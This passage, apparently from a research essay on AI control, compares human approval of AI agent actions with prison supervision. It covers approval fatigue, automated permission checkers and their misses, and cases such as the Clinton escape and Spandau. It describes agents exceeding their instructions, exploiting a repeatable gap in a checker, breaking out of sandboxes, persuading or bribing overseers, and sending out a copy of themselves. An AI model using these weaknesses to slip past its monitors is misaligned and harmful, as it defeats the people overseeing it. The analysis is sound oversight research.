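The last improvement is uncertain, because the data are also compatible with no difference between the log and the statement. Most of the benefit came from giving people the information at all. People also took longer to decide when they had the information, with a median of 33 seconds for the best display and 16 for the ordinary prompt, so better prompts can roughly double the labour per request. In eight hours without a pause, a reviewer could handle about 870 requests with the best display and 1,770 with the ordinary prompt.

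| Experiment | Harmful requests | Share that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompt | One per session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best display | 6 of 12 | 76% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |

One likely reason for the gap is how common the harmful requests were. People who see a harmful request every minute learn to expect them. Similarly, people searching baggage images missed fewer targets when half the images contained one. The experiments also differed in the wording of the prompts, the length of the sessions and the people involved, so the frequency of harmful requests may account for only part of the gap. Anthropic's testers were in the position closest to that of someone overseeing an agent that behaves well for months and then makes one dangerous request.

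In Yan's experiment, asking people to judge fewer actions did not make them better at rejecting those that went beyond the task. For 44 participants, an AI model approved eight of the harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% among participants who judged every action. Another 35 set rules in advance, but 114 of their 140 rules told the assistant to ask each time, and when it asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task. The comparison with this last group is weaker because Yan did not assign all of its members at random.

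### What programmers do at work

Outside the laboratory, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of requests if one in 10,000 were harmful. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Some of those rejections are probably about design rather than danger, but they show that users often object when they can judge what they are shown.

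Many users turn permission prompts off, which is clearer evidence that the prompts wear people down. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with all prompts disabled, and 62% of users have at some point disabled either all prompts or those for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents working with files and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them.

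Knowing about the risks does not seem to make people more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 programmers, 64% of whom often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. It was 70% among people who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among people who had not. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear of and how freely they approve actions. Programmers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than others, for six of the seven types of action.

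*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 practitioners. 48% said they read permission requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Focusing on these requests is a sensible way to ration attention, if practitioners do what they report. But some testers approved clearly dangerous commands, which suggests that some people overestimate how careful they are.

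Only one of these studies followed the same people for months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews in which 400 people judged code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 28% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of code written by humans did not rise in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

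Yu and colleagues think habit explains this change better than justified trust, but they did not measure the code's quality, and all the main agents received updates during the period. The change would be reasonable if the agents had improved enough. The drop in comments is also ambiguous, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to write.

Some experienced users may be replacing manual approval with watching the agent and interrupting it. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Wu and colleagues cite usage records showing that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting may work well for a bad edit to a file, but it comes too late for an action that takes a second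 and cannot be undone.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

Emre Turan simulates a tiring reviewer in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. A guard program scores each action for risk, allows the low-scoring ones and refers the rest to a person. The chance that this person stops a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of requests reviewed so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer stops every dangerous action up to a capacity of C requests. The chance of stopping a dangerous action then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%. If C is 25, the chance is 50% at the fiftieth request and 20% from the sixty-fifth onwards.

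Turan applied the model to 125 actions, 83 of them dangerous. With C = 25, referring every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy referred 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. The guard program missed some dangerous actions under this policy, but the reviewer was less tired and caught enough of the others to make up for it. With C = 50, referring every action let 39% of the dangerous ones through, and the best policy let 22% through.

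Turan assumed this decline and did not measure it. As Turan acknowledges, the advantage of referring fewer actions follows from that assumption. A further study would have to establish whether real reviewers decline in this way, and how quickly. The model also has a single reviewer who never rests. If five fresh reviewers took 25 actions each, the formula would let nothing dangerous through, so an institution that can afford more staff could solve the same problem without referring fewer actions.

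The assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect matters even more. Anthropic's testers stopped only 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions. If that were the best a reviewer could do, even reviewers who were always fresh would let 83% through, and saving their attention would achieve little until the prompts or the incentives improved.

### The irony of automation

A reviewer can recover from fatigue by resting, but has to relearn a lost skill. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". The more an automated system does, the less its human operator practices and the less the operator knows about the current state of the work. The operator is then badly prepared to take over when the system fails, and the failures left to people tend to be the unusual ones.

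Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect on those who oversee them. Programmers who let an agent write their code become less familiar with it and struggle to find even simple faults. Beginners may never learn enough to judge the agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

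The evidence for lost skill is less direct than the evidence for careless approval. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on weaker critical thinking among people who use AI, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with its help. These studies concern people who hand their own work to AI. None of the approval studies above tested whether the same person became less able over several months to recognise a dangerous action. The reviewers who approved more code over time may have stopped checking it carefully without losing the ability to do so.

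A professional overseer of a confined agent would also have a different job from a programmer with a deadline, who gains from approving requests because approval gets the work done. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating these roles, so that nobody who benefits from an approval decides on it. That removes one reason for haste, but an overseer who never does the underlying work may understand the requests less well. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also recommend regular practice without AI and planting errors to test whether overseers catch them. Anyone who misses too many would get a break, a new assignment or retraining.

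Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that trained overseers with better tools would fail to adapt.

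### Supervising agents like employees

The journalist Timothy B. Lee found approval prompts ineffective when he tested Claude Code. He often did not understand what a command was for, grew annoyed with the prompts and gave blanket permission for many common commands. Yet in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI, he concludes that organisations can control agents with methods they already use on people. Employers have always hired people who might pursue their own interests, and they seldom approve their every step.

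Least privilege means giving a worker access only to what the task requires. This is easier with software than with employees, because a company can run a separate copy of the agent for each task in a sandbox, an environment isolated from everything else. Nobody has to watch the copy while it works. A person reviews the result and can delete the copy if the work is bad. Software companies also run automatic tests, release changes to a few users first and keep old versions so they can reverse mistakes.

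Lee responds to a 2024 warning from the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their colleagues that competition might force organisations to cut back on human checks. Banks and hospitals already accept slow reviews because mistakes hurt them more than delays do. If a factory takes months to build, a week spent reviewing an agent's blueprint makes little difference to when the factory opens.

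This argument has merit because the approach replaces hundreds of small decisions with a few large ones that people can think about. Users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they do think about them. A sandbox also limits damage whether or not anyone is paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that agents present related changes for review as a batch, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

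Reviewing finished work also has weaknesses. The code reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study approved more as time went on, and 69% of the programmers in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. Old versions let a company restore a deleted file but not retrieve a leaked one. Occasional checks deter ordinary employees because they have salaries and reputations to lose, and an AI agent may have nothing comparable.

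One reader replied to Lee that a sandbox works only if the agent cannot break out, and human approval works only if the agent cannot talk people into giving it. Lee does not expect AI systems to become vastly more capable than people, so the two disagree partly because they have different agents in mind. Lee's methods seem adequate for a limited agent that makes honest mistakes, where companies apply them properly. They are less reassuring for an agent that would do serious harm if released, because one sandbox failure could be enough to let it do that harm.

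### Replacing the overseer with software

Anthropic's response to approval fatigue was to take most of the decisions away from users. The checker from the tester experiment is now the starting mode in Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works:

1. Actions such as reading files, or editing them inside the project, go ahead without a check.
2. A fast filter examines the remaining actions and flags anything that might be dangerous.
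3. A slower check reasons about each flagged action and decides whether to block it.

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the slower check reduced this to 0.4%. The checker reads the user's instructions and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot persuade it to approve an action. Gomes and McPeak of the software company Cursor justify a similar automated reviewer by saying that people stop reading prompts after they have seen enough of them.

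A software checker does not get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, its performance stayed the same regardless of session length. It also saves labour. A programmer who spends 16 seconds on each of 200 prompts a day spends nearly an hour on them, and staffing a post around the clock takes about five people. Software is also far easier to test than people, because a company can run a thousand planted commands overnight without making the checker more alert the next day.

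Some evidence from real use suggests that the checker helps. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the checker. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, found a considerably higher miss rate on tasks where the limits of the user's permission were unclear, partly because the checker did not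 examine some file edits.

Harmless actions can also look identical to dangerous ones. A command to clear out old files and rebuild a program may be safe in one project and destructive in another. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) found that automated approvers which read only the text of a command blocked both dangerous commands and harmless ones that looked the same. Approvers that could observe a command's effects did better on both kinds. Human reviewers would probably benefit from the same information.

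A checker that stops 89% of dangerous actions would have a 69% chance of missing at least one of ten attempts if its errors were independent. They may not be, because software can make the same mistake every time, so an agent that finds a gap may be able to use it repeatedly. Claude Code limits repeated attempts by returning to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, but people approved 86% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own experiment. When no user is present, the program stops instead, which would be the safer rule for a confined agent.

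People must also decide what the checker should block, investigate what it misses and update it when the agent changes. There are fewer of these maintainers than of the overseers they replace, so an agent or its allies would have fewer people to bribe. But one corrupt maintainer could weaken the restrictions in every session at once, so the maintainers still need oversight themselves.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to important systems carefully themselves rather than rely on the checker. If the checker handles everything else, those users will face the hardest decisions with little recent practice, much as Bainbridge described. Planted requests could keep them in practice, though reviewing them would take some of the time the checker saves.

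## Prison records and the 2015 escape from Clinton

Prison staff supervise people who may have a lot to gain by corrupting them, and prison services record how many staff they catch. In England and Wales, dismissals of prison and probation staff for misconduct rose from 181 in 2022 to 397 in 2024, according to the Prisoners' Advice Service's *Number of prison and probation staff dismissed for misconduct doubles*. The misconduct included smuggling contraband, having sexual relationships with prisoners, and illegally looking up confidential information.

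It is unclear which employees these figures cover. City AM's *Ministry of Justice sacks 849 staff over misconduct in three years* gives the same two numbers for the whole ministry, including its courts and headquarters, and dates the 181 to 2021. Inside Time's *More prison staff appear in court as 1,000 staff have been disciplined* reports 405 dismissals among prison and probation staff in the year to March 2025, up from 287 the year before. Since 405 is more than City AM's total for the entire ministry, the sources probably use different periods or definitions, but all of them show a large rise.

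His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS), which runs the public prisons, had 67,604 people on full pay at the end of March 2025 (Ministry of Justice, 2025). The 405 dismissals come to 6.0 per 1,000 staff. If the 397 dismissals belong to the whole ministry, which had 94,646 staff, that rate is 4.2 per 1,000. Disciplinary cases of all kinds are more common. HMPPS recorded 11 per 1,000 staff in 2022/23, 16 in 2023/24 and 19 in 2024/25. Among prison officers, the 2024/25 rate was 32 per 1,000.

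Convictions are much rarer. *Prison Officers* (Richards, 2026), a written answer to the British Parliament, gives the number of officers convicted of misconduct in public office over an inappropriate relationship with a prisoner, meaning any relationship that compromises an officer's ability to do the job. A second answer from Richards gives the number of prisoners involved in proven cases, which may include cases against other prison staff.

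| Year | Officers convicted | Per 1,000 officers | Prisoners involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 3 | 0.14 | 5 |
| 2022 | 5 | 0.23 | 5 |
| 2023 | 12 | 0.55 | 17 |
| 2024 | 6 | 0.27 | 10 |
| 2025 | 15 | 0.68 | 22 |

The rates assume 22,000 officers throughout, the number in June 2026. Chance alone could explain the swings between 2023 and 2025, but not the rise from 8 convictions in the first three years to 33 in the last three. Convictions also come well after the offence. Inside Time's report, which gives disciplinary figures up to March 2025, includes the sentencing of a former officer for a relationship in May 2023.

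### More corruption or better detection

The number of staff caught is the number who break the rules multiplied by the chance of catching each one. Four hundred dismissals could mean 800 offenders with a 50% chance of being caught, or 4,000 with a 10% chance. If dismissals double, the number of offenders may have doubled, or the chance of catching each one may have.

The ministry attributes the increase to better detection, particularly by a stronger anti-corruption unit. Richards gives the same explanation and adds stronger vetting, although better vetting of recruits should lower the count by reducing the number of offenders. The detection explanation may well be right, but it comes from the department that would be held responsible for a rise in corruption.

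Separating the two would take a measure that does not depend on suspicion, such as tests of people chosen at random. HMPPS carried out 56,679 random drug tests on prisoners in the year to March 2026. But HMPPS (2026) reports that too few prisons consistently met their required level of testing to give a reliable estimate of drug use. Even a good estimate would be only a rough guide to staff corruption, because visitors and drones also bring in drugs.

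Barrington, Silverman and Hutton (2021), in *Corruption in UK Prisons*, found that the available data could not establish how common corruption was or how well the measures against it worked. In 2006 a leaked police report had claimed that there were at least 1,000 corrupt prison staff, and 15 years later policymakers had little better evidence. The chance of detection probably varies from prison to prison. Adrian Usher, the prisons and probation ombudsman, says that colleagues at the same prison investigate nearly all complaints about staff conduct (Prisoners' Advice Service, *Prison and probation ombudsman calls for independent body to scrutinise prison staff conduct*).

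Staff turnover makes the rates harder to interpret. According to HMPPS's *HM Prison and Probation Service workforce quarterly* (2026), 8.9% of officers left in the year to June 2026, and 30.2% of those in post had less than three years' service. About 2,100 new officers joined that year, and at that pace about 43,000 people would hold the 22,000 posts over ten years. If courts convicted 15 of them a year, that would be 6.8 convictions per 1,000 posts but only 3.5 per 1,000 people. Each officer is therefore less likely to be corrupt than the rate per post suggests, but a prisoner looking for a corruptible officer meets twice as many candidates. Turnover can also hide misconduct. Resignations made up 62% of that year's departures, and an officer who resigns before a disciplinary hearing may never be counted among the dismissals.

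### The night counts at Clinton

The most detailed account of how supervision fails inside a prison comes from New York, where two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from the maximum-security Clinton Correctional Facility in Dannemora on 6 June 2015. The state's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott, published a report of about 150 pages a year later. Her office had questioned more than 170 witnesses, according to Courthouse News' *Watchdog Slams Officials for NY Prison Escape*.

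Sweat left his cell on 85 nights over about three months to prepare the escape. Officers should have made more than 400 counts while he was away. Any one of them would have exposed him if done properly, according to the report, as quoted by the television station WTSP. The rules required officers to see "skin and breathing or other movement" (Newser, *Key to Inmates' Storied Escape*, 2016), so a dummy in the bed should not have fooled anyone.

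Officers skipped the rounds and falsified the records to show that they had made them. One officer who was on duty on the night of the escape said, "We'd get lazy." Officers testified that they read books or did crossword puzzles instead of making rounds, according to The New York Times' *'Systemic' Lapses Found in Escape of 2 Killers From Dannemora Prison*.

The other checks were little better. Officers carried out 15 cell inspections in the months before the escape and missed half a dozen hacksaw blades. A search of Matt's cell that March, which measured about 48 square feet, missed a hole more than a foot wide in the back wall, according to WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* (2016). WRVO's *Report calls security lapses at Dannemora prison 'inexcusable'* (2016) reports that staff at the front gate did not check bags and used the metal detectors irregularly.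 Hardly anyone inspected the tunnels.

The report called these lapses longstanding. State officials claimed that nobody had escaped from Clinton before, according to Prison Legal News' *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High-profile Escape*. That may be wrong, since the Vermont newspaper Seven Days mentions a historian who gave talks on earlier escapes. Either way, the prison had gone a long time without an escape while its officers neglected the checks meant to prevent one. Anyone judging the counts by the number of escapes, or by the signed records, would have thought they were working.

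### What Mitchell and Palmer received

Two employees helped the prisoners, and press accounts describe no payment of money to either. Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who supervised the tailor shop where both men worked, smuggled in food and later hacksaw blades and other tools. She also agreed to drive the getaway car but did not turn up.

In return, Mitchell got affection, or the appearance of it. She told investigators she had believed that a "younger guy would actually like an older woman". According to the report, she professed love for Sweat in secret notes and had sexual encounters with Matt. Sweat said he had written to her only to "placate her". A judge sentenced Mitchell to a minimum of two years and four months in prison and a maximum of seven years.

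Gene Palmer, an officer with 27 years' service, exchanged favours with prisoners. Good Morning America's *Corrections Officer Gene Palmer Gave Prison Escapees Paint and Tools in Exchange for Art* quotes his statement that Matt gave him elaborate paintings and information about other prisoners' offences. Palmer supplied paint, brushes and hamburger meat, arranged moves for prisoners, and let Sweat alter electrical boxes behind the cells. According to a criminal complaint, he also gave Matt and Sweat pliers and a screwdriver on four occasions. He delivered a package of frozen meat in which Mitchell had hidden tools, though both he and Mitchell said he did not know the tools were there. He served four months of a six-month jail sentence.

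Palmer made a terrible bargain by the logic of the no-bribe condition, risking a long career, and presumably his pension, for some paintings and tips. He may never have weighed the risk against the reward. He said he had not realised that his help made escape easier, and he saw trading with prisoners as a normal part of the job. In a 2000 radio interview, reported by Good Morning America, he described a "rat system" in which staff used the threat of informing to keep prisoners in line. The threat of dismissal does little to deter an officer who regards forbidden trades as good prison management.

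The favours also grew gradually. Mitchell began with food, and Palmer was buying paint about two years before the escape, so neither had to decide at the outset to help two murderers get out. No single accomplice had to do everything, because Mitchell could get blades through the front gate and Palmer could carry a package to the cells.

Managers had reasons to intervene. Mitchell had long had a reputation for being too close to prisoners, and officials were looking into her relationship with Sweat by February 2015, but they failed to interview relevant witnesses. A supervisor testified that staff shortages and production pressures had left no option but to put Mitchell in charge of the shop. A lack of staff plausibly weakened supervision there. It is a less convincing explanation for the missed counts, because officers did crosswords in time they could have spent walking past the cells.

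Matt and Sweat had earned places in Clinton's honour block through good behaviour. Prisoners there could cook, do their own laundry and work as assistants to plumbers and electricians. In the inspection game, the threat of losing such privileges helps to deter rule-breaking. They were almost all that the prison could take away from Sweat, who was already serving life without parole. But the privileges also gave both men more freedom and more contact with staff, which are useful for planning an escape.

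### Why 400 counts failed together

If each count had an independent chance p of revealing that Sweat was missing, the chance that all 400 would miss him is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. This is below 5% for any p greater than

1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.0075.

If the counts were independent, we could say with 95% confidence that each had less than a 0.75% chance of detecting an empty bed, far lower than we would expect if officers were actually looking. Even with a 10% chance of detection per count, the chance that every count would miss Sweat's absence would have been about one in two quintillion.

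The calculation is biased because it starts from a known escape. Prisoners caught on the first night do not become the subject of a long report, so the cases that reach the public overstate how badly counts work in general. But this bias cannot make it plausible that officers made 400 separate attempts to spot an empty bed and failed each time through bad luck. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, prisoners would have to make about two quintillion such series of excursions, on average, before one went unnoticed.

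A much better explanation is a common-cause failure. Officers were not making the counts properly, and many they did not make at all. Let c be the chance that the officers on a unit habitually skip their counts, and let each count have a chance p of success if they do not. The chance that n counts all miss an absent prisoner is then

c + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ.

The table uses p = 70%, roughly the share of rare targets that people found in the baggage-search experiments, and assumes c = 20%. About five counts were due each night that Sweat was out of his cell.

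| Counts due | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance that all miss, with a 20% chance of habitual skipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 44% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20% |
| 400 | practically zero | 20% |

Five counts give very good protection if they fail independently, but with habitual skipping the risk never falls below 20%, however many counts the rules require. If Clinton's managers had scheduled twice as many rounds, they could have received twice as many false records. To reduce c, someone outside the unit has to check whether the rounds take place, for example by reviewing camera footage or arranging for a bed to be empty and seeing who reports it.

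The laboratory findings on attention help little here, because they concern people who are watching but miss what is in front of them. Shorter shifts do not help if the officer stays at the desk instead of making the round. Boredom may still have played a part, since an officer who has found every prisoner in bed for years can easily conclude that the next round is pointless.

Prisoners can also learn which officers skip their rounds. According to Prison Legal News, Matt and Sweat chose a night when an officer who did not make late checks was on duty. The average rate of proper counts across all officers would therefore have overstated the protection that night.

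The people who should have caught officers skipping their duties had ties to those officers. WSHU's *Report Finds Multiple Failings Led To 2015 Prison Break* (2016) reports the Inspector General's concern that too many of the prison department's internal investigators were former guards, who were reluctant to speak ill of old colleagues. Several officers refused to cooperate with her inquiry even after receiving immunity, and some employees testified that they could not remember the names of people they regularly worked with. Seven Days adds that prisons are the largest employer in that part of New York and that children often follow their parents into the work, so an officer who reports a colleague may be reporting a neighbour or a cousin.

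The officers' union blamed a "few bad actors" and asked for more guards and better training. That explanation fits Mitchell and Palmer reasonably well, but 400 missed counts over 85 nights point to a habit that several officers shared and their supervisors tolerated. Extra guards who picked up the same habit would have increased the payroll without improving security. In *O'Donnell Statement Regarding the Inspector General Report on Clinton Escape*, O'Donnell, who chaired the state assembly's corrections committee, instead blamed biased internal investigations and proposed an independent ombudsman for prisons.

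### The manhunt, the reforms and the 2018 inspections

More than 1,000 officers searched for three weeks. A Border Patrol agent shot and killed Matt on 26 June, and two days later a state trooper shot and captured Sweat near the Canadian border. The search cost New York $23 million in overtime, and repairs cost another $573,000. The overtime money would have paid for one round-the-clock post, at $1 million a year, for 23 years. But Clinton already had officers on duty at night, and a relatively cheap way of checking their work might have prevented the escape.

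The state regained control of both men, and they killed nobody while they were free, so in that sense the breach was reversible. But many other prisoners complained that guards had beaten or threatened them after the escape, and Prison Legal News reports that a legal aid group filed a complaint on behalf of more than 60.

The department installed new cameras and security gates, retrained staff and appointed a new superintendent, according to the Associated Press' *The Latest* (2016). It also broke up the honour block and searched cells more often. Seven Days counted at least nine guards and three administrators who lost their jobs over the escape or the reported beatings. The Inspector General recommended better screening of employees, diligent night counts and strict rules on contact between staff and prisoners, among other measures, according to Lake Oconee Breeze's *On one-year anniversary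 of dramatic prison break* (2016). Two murderers had already escaped from New York's maximum-security prison at Elmira in 2003, in circumstances that the report described as similar.

Leahy Scott's office later made surprise inspections at Clinton and three other state prisons, which BTPM's *Inspector General finds persistent security lapses at Clinton-Dannemora, other state prisons* (2018) describes. Inspectors found officers asleep on duty, unlocked basement doors and unsecured confidential prisoner records. At Clinton and at Upstate Correctional Facility they found mattresses, blankets, alarm clocks and a hammock. Officers who bring alarm clocks have planned to sleep, so drowsiness alone does not explain the lapses in supervision. The department suspended seven officers without pay.

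The inquiry had begun with another relationship in Clinton's tailor shop. Between May and September 2017, a civilian worker exchanged love letters with a prisoner and smuggled in beef jerky, sweets and cash. The worker was giving the prisoner money rather than taking bribes. A prison that checked its staff only for unexplained income would have missed this case, and Mitchell's too.

Supervision worked better the second time in that an officer noticed the worker acting strangely and the police made an arrest before anyone escaped. The Inspector General also credited the department with real reforms, including thermal detection and more thorough cell inspections. The sleeping kits suggest that the night shift's habits changed more slowly than the prison's equipment. Still, surprise inspections uncovered the problem without an escape to prompt them, something the old system of signed records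 had not done.

### How rare escapes are

Clinton is weak evidence about the typical prison, because the public learned about its night counts only after they had failed and the escape was investigated. Prisons where nobody escapes seldom get such an investigation, whether or not their officers do the counts.

Escape statistics avoid part of this problem because they cover every prison in a system. In England and Wales, HMPPS recorded no escapes from prison in the year to March 2026, and no more than four in any year since the year to March 2005. Four escapes among roughly 80,000 prisoners would be one for every 20,000. Category A prisoners, whose escape would be the most dangerous, have escaped only twice in 29 years, a count that includes journeys outside prison. If the system held 500 of them at a time, an illustrative number, the hazard rate would be about one in 7,250 a year, and a given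 prisoner would have about a 1.4% chance of escaping within a century. Two escapes are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be three or four times higher, but custody this reliable is hard to reconcile with the claim that human supervision is bound to fail soon.

Guards are only part of the reason few prisoners escape. Most prisoners probably never make a serious attempt, since they will be released eventually and an escape would lengthen their time inside. Walls and locks also work while officers sleep, which may be why Clinton could neglect its prisoner counts for so long. A prison with good walls can therefore have a low escape rate even if its supervision is poor.

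Escapes are rare even in transit, where there is no perimeter wall. Private contractors in England and Wales made 589,420 escort journeys in the year to March 2026, and prisoners escaped on 11 of them, or about one in 54,000. Each journey lasts only hours and staff have one task, so this is evidence that close supervision works over short periods.

Prisons release far more people by mistake than escape. HMPPS released 192 prisoners in error that year, through failures such as miscalculated sentences and misplaced warrants, none of which required anyone to bribe or deceive an officer. The figure for the previous year rose from 258 to 312 as late reports came in, so the service sometimes takes months to record that it has released the wrong person. An institution holding a dangerous agent would have to guard against its own clerical errors as well as against the agent.

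Prisons are also much worse at controlling what passes through their walls than at keeping people inside. Staff in England and Wales recorded 11,916 finds of mobile phones and 26,630 finds of drugs in the same year, not counting anything they missed. A phone doesn't get a prisoner out, but an AI system might need only an unauthorised connection to send out instructions or a copy of itself. For such a system, the phones are therefore a closer comparison than the escapes.

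## Decades of custody at Spandau and Guantánamo

Most prisoners in England and Wales will eventually be released, but Spandau in West Berlin and the American military prison at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba guarded a few men for decades, some of them with no release date. Budget records from both prisons show what it costs to guard people indefinitely.

### Four powers and seven prisoners

In July 1947 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union, which jointly occupied Berlin, moved seven leading Nazis into Spandau to serve the sentences they had received at Nuremberg. The building had room for about 600 prisoners. Three of the seven went home early because of ill health, and a fourth left in 1956 at the end of a ten-year sentence. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, and Baldur von Schirach, the Nazi youth leader, completed twenty-year sentences in 1966. For the next 21 years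 the only prisoner was Rudolf Hess, once Hitler's deputy, who was serving a life sentence.

The four powers took monthly turns running the prison. Marten Van Heuven, an American legal adviser in Berlin in the 1960s, described the arrangement in an interview published by ADST, an association that collects diplomats' oral histories. The Americans took over the outer guard from the Soviets each December and handed it to the British in January. Each power also had its own governor and civilian warders. Cecil Lyon, the deputy American commandant in the early 1950s, recalled that the prisoners lost weight in the Soviet months and gained it in the American ones.

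### What Hess cost

Nobody seems to have published the full cost of Spandau. A minister told the British Parliament that West Germany paid £38,125 in 1965 and Britain paid £6,666, but had no figures for the other three powers (Hansard, 1966). In 1966 Time gave the annual cost as $106,750, which is exactly the West German share at the exchange rate of the day, so it is not a second estimate.

Guinness World Records' *Most expensive prison per inmate* gives a 1976 estimate of $415,000 for maintaining Spandau's staff of 105. In 1978 the West Berlin government paid DM 945,000, according to Hansard (1979). West Germany covered another DM 150,000 of British spending, and Britain paid its warders £25,732. The Christian Science Monitor's *In Spandau prison, Rudolph Hess leads a Spartan life* put the cost to West German taxpayers at $670,000 in 1985.

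The table converts these figures to dollars at each year's exchange rate, and then to 2018 prices using the American consumer price index.

| Year | Prisoners | What the figure includes | Cost in 2018 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3 | West German and British shares | $1.0 million |
| 1976 | 1 | Maintaining a staff of 105 | $1.8 million |
| 1978 | 1 | West Berlin's share, some British spending, British warders' pay | $2.3 million |
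| 1985 | 1 | Cost to West German taxpayers | $1.6 million |

The cost in dollars appears to fall after 1978 because the dollar was unusually strong in 1985. In marks, the cost rose from about 1.1 million to roughly 2 million.

Staffing at Spandau did not fall when Speer and Schirach were released, leaving Hess as the only prisoner. Having fewer prisoners saved some food and laundry, but the watchtowers still needed soldiers. Time counted 79 staff in 1966, shortly before the two men left. In 1985 an officer, 37 soldiers and about four dozen German employees were looking after Hess alone.

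Those soldiers are mostly missing from the costs. Divided among everybody who worked there in 1985, $670,000 comes to less than $8,000 each, so it can hardly have included the soldiers' full pay. A British minister said in 1970 that the military guard was "not a charge on public funds" (Hansard (1970)), presumably because the troops were in Berlin anyway. Leaving out their pay is fair if they had no other useful work to do, but an institution that had to hire its own guards would need to include it.

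A soldier at Guantánamo cost $108,000 a year in 2018. At that rate, 38 soldiers would add $4.1 million to the cost of Hess's custody, bringing it to nearly $6 million a year. Van Heuven remembered the guard as roughly a company, and if that meant 100 soldiers, the total would be about $12 million. Both totals are rough, and Soviet and French conscripts certainly cost less than American volunteers on an island. But both are in the same range as the cost of holding a prisoner at Guantánamo, whereas the published figures for Spandau are far lower.

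### Notes, a camera and a suicide

Under Spandau's original rules, the prisoners could have no newspapers and nobody was supposed to talk to them. Yet Speer smuggled out thousands of notes over twenty years and later turned a selection into a bestselling diary, according to *Tales from Spandau*, Goda's history based on the prison's records. Even 2,000 notes would average about two a week. Sympathetic employees carried messages out within a few years of the prisoners' arrival, and one prisoner had a steady supply of forbidden cognac.

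Monthly rotation did little to stop this, because it mainly replaced the soldiers in the towers, who had orders to stay away from the prisoners. The warders and governors, who met the prisoners face to face, could stay for years. In the bribery experiments, rotation worked by separating the official from the person offering the bribe.

Eugene Bird, the American commandant from 1964, had years to get to know Hess. He smuggled in a miniature Minox camera and shot a roll of film of Hess, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Clandestine photographs of Rudolf Hess sitting in his hospital bed*. The two men also secretly worked on a book. When Bird's superiors took official notice in 1971, they put him under house arrest and made him resign, though he claimed that several of them had known about the book and encouraged it. As with Joyce Mitchell at Clinton, a personal relationship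 seems to have mattered more than money. Bird was also in charge of the American warders, so a warder who noticed the camera would have had to report his own superior.

Other rules weakened because the staff no longer believed in them. Jonathan Greenwald, a legal adviser in the 1970s, was supposed to monitor Hess's letters and admitted in the ADST interviews to doing so "in a very loose way". He and his colleagues thought Hess had a right to private letters to his family, and they may well have been correct. Hess was by then about eighty and had no prospect of returning to politics, so relaxing the censorship was probably sensible as well as kind. Relaxing rules in this way would be dangerous with an agent that only seemed harmless.

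On 17 August 1987 Hess killed himself at the age of 93, though his family alleged murder and Bird also voiced suspicions. Goda calls him "the most heavily guarded prisoner in the world", and the Allied powers struggled to explain how he had managed it. The most likely explanation is that most of the guards were there to stop people from crossing the walls, so the hundred or so soldiers outside made escape or rescue very difficult but couldn't see what he was doing in a room.

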